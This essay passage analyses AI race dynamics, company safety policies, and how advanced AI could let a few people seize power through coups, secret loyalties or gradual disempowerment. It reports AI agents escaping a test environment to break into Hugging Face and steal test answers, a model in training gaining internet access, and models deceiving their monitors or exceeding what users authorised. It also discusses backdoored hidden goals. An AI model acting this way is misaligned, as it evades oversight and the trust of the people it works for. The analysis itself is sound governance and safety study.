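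OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But the September message also came out in the court case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The founders wrote it privately, five years before ChatGPT, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing. At least a few of the people who shaped the industry sincerely expected AGI to give its owner something like absolute power.

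The belief changed what they did. In July 2017 Sutskever urged his colleagues to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and in 2019 OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, created an arm that could take investors' money. These steps made the race faster and more expensive, but they didn't by themselves make anyone careless.

The emails also contain an argument for putting safety ahead of winning. In January 2018 Musk warned that, without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Brockman answered that OpenAI should expand but also put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted a "better red than dead" outlook, the reverse of the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear officials will adopt. However, he expected AGI within about ten years, and it is easy to promise not to cut corners when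 AGI is that far off.

The founders' forecasts of who would win have been less accurate. In December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0 per cent chance of mattering without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. OpenAI later raised billions, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but Google's supposedly unbeatable lead lasted only a few years. In a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In December 2026 the three leading American companies are still within months of one another.

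A pitch to investors is weaker evidence of sincere belief than a private email, because investors pay more for a company that expects to win everything. By January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing the trillions of dollars at stake as part of the problem. Quartz reports that he called them a "trap".

### What American officials expect to win

The 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, comes closest of any official document to the idea of a decisive prize. It calls for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

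The White House has usually described the prize more broadly, as continued American dominance rather than a decisive strategic advantage. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan's more than 90 measures, justified them by arguing that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The plan also included tests of frontier models for national-security risks and research on making AI more controllable.

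In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research, but it does not set up a crash programme to build AGI.

Government spending on AI is also far below the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the United States spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the bomb, and the same share today would be about $120 billion. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI was much closer to the Manhattan Project's scale, at more than $109 billion in 2024.

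Trump came much closer to the idea of a decisive prize on 13 September 2026. When a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

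Here a head of government used the prize as a reason to reject limits, as step 5 predicts. Trump's statements show what he thinks is at stake, but they were a poor guide to what he did next. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

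### Safety rules with an exception for competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If another company releases or even develops such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own required safeguards accordingly.

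OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then lower its safeguards only if it met three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, shortened the clause's opening to "we may adjust our requirements". Critics focused on that phrase. Fortune (2025) reported their objections, including those of Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who saw a race to the bottom.

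The clause makes some sense for misuse. If terrorists can already plan an attack with a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help them. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies each run a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 19 per cent, so the second model nearly doubles the danger. OpenAI's first condition ought to rule out a change that adds to the risk in this way, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

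If every leading company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could lower the standards of all the others, although none would fall quite to its level. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they may also consider the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this decides the outcome.

From 2024, a note in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors were pushing ahead.

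This is some of the best evidence for step 5, because a company with a reputation for caution removed a limit on itself and named competition as a reason. But it doesn't show that Anthropic released a more dangerous model as a result. The OpenAI clause is weaker evidence because it only describes what the company might do, and the clause may not last much longer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or passed the framework's danger levels.

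### Shorter tests and departing staff

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people who tested OpenAI's new models for dangerous abilities had only days, compared with several months for GPT-4 in 2023. Its sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions the reports of shorter reviews.

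OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This may be partly true, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months, and a program can check only for the dangers its developers thought of. To settle this, someone would have to run both the short test and the long one on the same model and compare the results.

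Staff have also left in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with everyone's lives in a race to superintelligence. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists employee resignations among the pressures on OpenAI that month.

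People who resign from AI companies in protest know what happens inside them, and often give up a lot of money by leaving. But they are naturally the most worried, and colleagues who saw the same things chose to stay. Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts. For example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

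### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also produced the best evidence against step 5, though only after a serious failure. In July 2026, it was testing whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, could find security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. About 1,200 agents began exchanging techniques on a message board they had improvised. Some escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers.

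In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the reasons included the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

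Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Closer monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20 per cent.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

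During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow down its releases. No law forced OpenAI to accept these delays, and a company that cared only about winning would not have accepted them with two rivals so close behind.

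But the pauses were also responses to accidents, and a more cautious company might not have run 1,200 hacking agents with safeguards switched off. OpenAI was under political pressure, and it announced the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. It also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because a model that deceives its users is a bad product. The September training pause is better evidence of restraint because it affected models that customers had never seen.

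The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than the roughly two months that separated the leading companies, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will give up weeks for safety, but not whether it would accept a six-month delay if that meant losing the lead.

OpenAI's rivals did not clearly slow down in return. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no stronger model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic never agreed to this, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Even if it had agreed, Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in October would arguably have freed it from the promise. Meta, which was further behind, was speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, as the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

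### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

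Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

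His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the proposal. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui. Musk's support was more limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. The strongest models would then stay inside the companies that built them.

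The companies' statements can't establish that they face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign a joint appeal and then race ahead in secret. Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence, because it makes cheating harder. Anthropic gave METR's staff this kind of access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Both companies kept some power to redact what the evaluators publish.

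Critics also questioned Amodei's timing, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the theory that the essay was a marketing ploy, though Romero chooses to take Amodei at his word. A slowdown that kept companies in their current ranking would benefit a company near the top.

Amodei's plan also makes an exception for competitors, in this case China. He argues that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows, partly because he thinks Chinese projects would neglect alignment. He also fears that if China led, it could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei never explains which abilities China would have to lead in, by how much, or how a better model would give China factories full of drones.

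Amodei repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but rejected a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down therefore still believes that it matters enormously who builds AI first. His position is evidence for step 3 and, to some extent, against step 5.

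In the same essay, Amodei writes that the White House accord recommended steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Meta's participation is encouraging because companies that are behind have the most reason to cut corners. But the commitments are voluntary, and the deadline has not yet passed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested agreeing on limits to how capable models may become.

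### Whether China is racing

American companies and officials often justify haste by pointing to China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the idea of China racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

In July 2017 Musk emailed his OpenAI co-founders a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's aims included better farming and manufacturing, as well as security and surveillance. Musk wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be a reason to change course. Brockman agreed and replied with a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit company and eventually a government project. Neither cited evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

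There is now more evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming for superintelligence. Segal adds that under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government speeds the flow of technologies such as AI from civilian companies to the armed forces. If a Chinese company built AGI, the armed forces would probably get it soon afterward.

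Whatever Chinese companies aim for, the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, not for reaching AGI. China also lacks the means for an all-out race. Segal reports that in May 2025 it had about 15 per cent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, while the United States had 75 per cent.

China might be hiding a larger effort, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But with a fifth of its rival's computing power, China would have trouble running a secret project large enough to take the lead. The public evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of what the Chinese government is doing now, though not necessarily of what it will do next.

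The Chinese response to Amodei's essay shows how talk of a race could still draw China into one. His plan to slow down also included tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei considered these measures necessary for a safe slowdown, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw them as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Romero reports.

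### Games and experiments

Some researchers study simulated races because real ones are rare and secretive. The best-known exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development. Teams of players represent governments and companies, and decide over several rounds which technologies to develop and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years.

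In the games, races between teams were destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The game is useful for discovering what might go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often it would. The conclusions come from the organisers' observations rather than a controlled comparison. The organisers also wrote the rules, so the danger of racing in the game partly reflects their belief that racing is dangerous. To learn whether a larger prize causes more risk-taking, they would need to run the game many times, changing only the prize.

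Laboratory experiments can isolate causes better. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the experiment with paired players, falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. This fits the 2013 model, in which weaker teams take greater risks, better than it fits the idea that a leader will be more reckless because it has more to lose. If companies behave the same way, one that is behind, such as Meta or a Chinese start-up, would be a greater worry than the leader.

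The players had far less at stake than a real developer, which could make them either bolder or more careful than an executive. They also faced no pressure from regulators, worried employees or customers who might leave after an accident, whereas OpenAI faced pressure from all three when it paused.

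## How a lead could end in rule by a few people

A developer that won the race might have little to fear from regulators, employees or customers if its AI reliably obeyed it and did nearly all of the company's work. A few people could then end up ruling everyone else without anyone having lost control of an AI system or started a war.

### What counts as extreme power concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough of it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that became enormously rich but still obeyed elected governments would not qualify, because most people would still have a say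 in how they are governed. A junta that seized a country and fell two years later would not qualify either, because its rule was not entrenched.

Power today is unequal but widely spread. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no country produces more than about a quarter of world output. Walmart's revenue of $680 billion equals 0.6 per cent of world output.

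Extreme power concentration differs from market concentration, in which a few firms dominate an industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Such companies can charge high prices, but governments can still tax and regulate them.

One country can also dominate the world without being ruled by a few people. If AI made the United States a hegemon, Americans could still vote out their president, although foreigners could not. The worst case is a dominant country ruled by a few people. Hadshar notes that someone who seized power in the United States or China could go on to dominate the world if that country led in AI.

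In an *AI takeover*, AI systems hold power, and even the people who built them lose it. Rule by a few people requires AI that obeys them, or at least appears to. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such rule could end in an AI takeover if the AI systems a person used to seize a country had only pretended to be loyal and later took power for themselves.

### Why rulers have always needed other people

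Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers and police had to follow orders, officials had to run the state, and workers had to pay the taxes that funded it. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but is expressing only his own views, cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion.

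People whose help a leader needs can refuse to give it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 50 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI replaced 45 of them, the chance would be 77 per cent.

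People don't decide independently whether to resist a coup, and this can help the plotters. Soldiers who oppose a coup may stay in their barracks if they think it has already succeeded. 80,000 Hours cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where only ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. The need for cooperation therefore protects some countries only weakly. It is a much stronger protection in mature democracies, which almost never have coups, partly because anyone tempted to join one expects most other people to refuse.

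AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. If machines could fight, administer and produce, a ruler would not have to persuade soldiers or officials, and could fund the state by taxing data centres instead of wages. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. It continued after Joseph Rotblat left, but could not have done so if most of his colleagues had left too. With enough capable AI, a similar project might need only the people who gave the orders.

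Earlier inventions replaced workers a few tasks at a time, and people moved on to work that machines could not do. The argument that AI could lead to extreme concentration of power requires AI and robots to do nearly everything rulers need, including physical work. If AI could write excellent software but not patrol a street, rulers would still need police, who could refuse orders. Partial automation would still matter, because a government that needed only a tenth as many officials could keep the most obedient ones.

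### AI that obeys its leaders above the law

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors for an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and hacking. The most obvious risk factor is an AI workforce with a *singular loyalty* to whoever heads the institution.

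A lead could end in rule by a few people even if nobody initially planned to seize power. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, so their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. As a result, nobody knows how the robots would respond to an illegal order until they receive one.

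Developers will find it hard to stop AIs from helping with coups, because a rule strict enough to prevent every coup could also block a lot of lawful work. Presidents and chief executives have legitimate authority, and an AI that queried every order would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law requires. An AI may also know less about the situation than a human officer would, which makes it easier to deceive about whether an order is legal.

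Competition can raise the risk of a coup even in a country that doesn't win the race. Militaries will probably be cautious about handing weapons to autonomous systems, but a government that fears falling behind may deploy them before resolving its concerns. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours.

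Davidson and colleagues recommend training government AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to take over the state. Leaders might accept such rules because a successor or rival could otherwise use the same AI against them. Some leaders also limit their own power voluntarily, as George Washington and most later US presidents did by not seeking a third term long before the law forbade it. But a leader who already wanted more power would have strong reason to resist the rules, so a country would do better to adopt them before the AI arrives.

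### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. A government could then write excellent rules, buy a military system that seemed to follow them, and still end up with an army that obeyed an outsider.

Davidson and colleagues think senior executives at AI companies are the people most likely to put secret loyalties into AI systems, though officials or foreign agents could also do it. Today this would take a lot of technical work, and many employees would have a chance to notice. If AI did most of the development, few people might see it happen. A compromised system that helped build its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that an army or a ministry used.

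There is still little evidence for this danger. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, which shows that hidden goals are possible. But the deception in these experiments is basic and easy to detect. A model that misbehaves when it sees a chosen phrase is also very different from one that works flexibly towards someone's interests for years.

Nobody knows whether auditors will be able to detect secret loyalties in AI models. Auditors can test a model in thousands of situations and examine its internal workings. A secret loyalty might also leave obvious traces in the training data, but auditors may not get to see that data. They would also be at a disadvantage if the company they were auditing had much better AI than they did. A large lead would therefore make secret loyalties harder to find as well as more dangerous.

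The main safeguards are independent audits and internal security that even the chief executive can't override. AI companies already have reasons to want both. For example, an audit that looks for a loyalty someone planted in a model may also find a goal the model acquired by accident.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have chips that together perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker, compared with about 20 million full-time researchers worldwide.

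The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, so the range is hardly a forecast. But even a million tireless experts would be a formidable staff for one person, especially if nobody outside the organization had anything similar.

Access to the best AI models could narrow in two ways. First, there may be fewer leading developers, because the cost of building the best models keeps rising or because a government merges the projects. Second, fewer people within each developer may be able to use its best models. Employees need access to a strong model while they help build the next one, but they might lose it if AI took over their jobs. A company might also withhold a model's most dangerous abilities from its staff for good safety reasons, but make an exception for the chief executive.

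The falling cost of matching existing models limits how long a developer can keep an ability to itself. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls to a third. Many more developers can therefore soon afford to build a model as good as last year's best. This is less reassuring if a year is long enough to seize power.

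### Models that stay inside the companies

Something like exclusive access already exists. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. In November 2026, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

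These employees were mainly worried about loss of control. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model from the public is a sensible precaution, but it means that a few thousand people at most have access to the strongest AI in the world. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which applies to the abuse of power as much as to accidents.

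Secrecy matters more when progress is faster. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a routine delay before release would leave the public's AI about as far behind the company's as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

The reports contain no sign that anyone at either company has used an internal model to gain political power. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model that deceives its own developers would also be a poor tool for a coup, because the plotters could not rely on it.

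The reports are also an example of people limiting their employers' power. Outsiders learned about the models because more than two dozen people were willing to talk. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. If AI replaced most of the staff, far fewer people would know enough to raise an alarm.

One compromise would be to give outsiders narrow access, for example through tools for science and mathematics. That would spread some of the benefits, but the companies would still decide who could use the models and for what. Giving auditors, courts and legislators access to the full models would do more to balance power, but it would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse, which is why the companies restrict access.

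### How likely rule by a few people is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI does what the people in charge of it intend.

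The probability could be much lower without these assumptions. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment has a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it does, the chance of both is 40 per cent. Those cases would contribute about 9 percentage points to the overall risk.

Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the leader of a democracy who allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which only company leaders take power account for about 8 per cent. nonplus considers them less likely mainly because a company would first have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger growing and has the means to stop it. Christiano gave a similar reason for doubting that a dominant firm could take over a state.

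These numbers support both sides of the argument about racing. If an autocracy in the lead is one of the greatest dangers, Amodei has a point that democracies should not let China take the lead. But a president working closely with a dominant AI company is just as prominent on the list, and a national race would encourage that kind of partnership. Katzke and Futerman warn that a democracy could win the race and still lose its freedom to its own leaders.

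nonplus produced these figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. A model like this can keep guesses consistent, but it adds no outside evidence about whether they are right. Small changes to the guesses can also change the result a lot. If a would-be ruler had to overcome three obstacles, with a 40 per cent chance at each, the chance of overcoming all three would be about 6 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance at each, it would be about 22 per cent.

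The threshold of 25 people also excludes a ruling class of 500 families, even though it would leave almost everyone else powerless. The ranking of the routes is therefore probably more useful than the total, because readers can judge the reason for it themselves: governments, unlike companies, already have armies and police.

### Losing power without a coup

A few people could also come to rule without anyone planning it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, in which the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

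Hadshar's article describes several ways a lead could end in rule by a few people. Even a selfish government now benefits when its citizens are healthy and educated, because they produce more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies. Some oil states already work roughly this way. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can have a rich source of income and still answer to its voters. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

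People might also find it harder to notice what was happening. If they relied on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them, they could vote freely and still be misled. Elections every four or five years might come too late if the economy changed completely between them. Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that she doubts checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speeds, will carry over naturally to AI.

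*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to function. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for workers, advisers and even companions, each organisation comes under pressure to use fewer humans, because those that refuse become less competitive. Companies that profit from automation can then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect human jobs.

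In this account, the process can happen without anyone wanting power. It could stop with a small group of owners in charge, or continue until AI systems make the important decisions and the owners have no more influence than anyone else.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone winning the race. A hundred evenly matched companies could replace their workers just as thoroughly as one, and competition would make them do it faster. Sharing AI widely is a good defence against a coup, but it would not by itself restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needed. Gradual disempowerment is therefore mostly an argument about automation, and only weak evidence that a *lead* in AI is dangerous.

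The gradual routes take time, so voters who saw their incomes and influence shrinking could tax AI companies, or give every citizen a share in them, while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that political influence may decline along with economic influence. Much depends on which goes first, because people who lose their wages can use the vote to replace them only while they still have it, and without either they have little to bargain with.

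Sudden and gradual routes could also combine. In one of Hadshar's fictional scenarios, an American company automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a secret council. The company gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the AI that advises all of its members. By 2035 the company's executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because the AI's advice already steers every important decision in their favor.

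### Why power might stay divided

People rarely give up power without a fight. A small group that tried to rule everyone would face opposition from other politicians, generals, billionaires, judges and foreign governments, nearly all of whom would be worse off if it succeeded. This is the best reason to expect power to stay divided, and 80,000 Hours accepts that extreme concentration is far from inevitable.

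Rival companies are also a useful check as long as they stay within months of one another. If automated research speeds up progress only slightly or briefly, no developer will get far enough ahead to escape that check. Ordinary customers would keep getting better AI, which could help them follow what their governments were doing and organise.

Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with a single leading project. They still see a serious danger even if several companies are similarly capable, because executives or senior officials could use their positions to seize power.

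Courts and legislatures are another obstacle, but they also depend on other people. A judge who rules against a president needs officials to carry out the ruling. Ball takes the title of his essay from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that "parchment barriers" were enough to restrain people who wanted power. Madison proposed dividing power so that ambitious people would check one another. If a president's AI could do the work of the whole executive branch, Congress and the courts would remain a serious check only if they had their own capable AI and a way to enforce their decisions.

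Seizing one government would also leave the others in place. No institution today makes all the important decisions, and foreign states with nuclear weapons could refuse a new dictator's demands, as Fearon argues. This is a strong objection to predictions of world rule, but foreign resistance would do little to protect the people of the country where the coup took place.

The sceptics are most persuasive if AI advances gradually and in public. People would then have time to see a threat and respond, as they have with earlier monopolies and would-be dictators. The danger is greatest if progress is fast and secret, because the people with the most to lose may not know they need to act.

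### One project or many

Many proposals to make the race safer would reduce the number of racers. If a country had only one AI project, that project would not need to cut its tests short to beat a domestic rival. In the 2013 race model, too, fewer teams usually means a lower risk of disaster. A single project could also more easily keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and thieves.

The same merger would remove much of what keeps power divided. No outside company would have the expertise to check the project's models, and the government and armed forces would depend on a single supplier. Whoever ran the project would need to corrupt or deceive only one organisation. A simple example shows how the two risks compare:

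| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of rule by a few people if there is no disaster | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of avoiding both | 76% | 72% |

In this example, the merger halves the risk of disaster but still makes a good outcome less likely. If rule by a few people is as bad as a disaster, merging is worthwhile only when it keeps the chance of such rule below about 16 per cent. If such rule is half as bad, the limit is about 27 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but anyone who recommends a merger is implicitly estimating the same quantities.

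People disagree about how bad rule by a few would be. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that AI would make everyone so rich that even powerless people lived well, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to be brutal. Hadshar does not find this very convincing, because people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and even kind rulers would not need to keep promises that became inconvenient. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

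Spreading AI as widely as possible is also dangerous, because a world in which anyone could build a biological weapon would not stay free for long. Ball therefore argues for a balance of power rather than the most radical decentralisation. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. If one went ahead, they would build in safeguards against a coup. A country could also keep several projects and hold them all to the same safety standards. The rival developers could then keep one another in check, but they would still be tempted to race.

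Stricter government control over AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president. If nonplus is right that heads of government are the greater danger, handing the companies' power to the executive branch could increase the overall risk. Oversight shared among legislators, courts and independent auditors would be safer, though slower.

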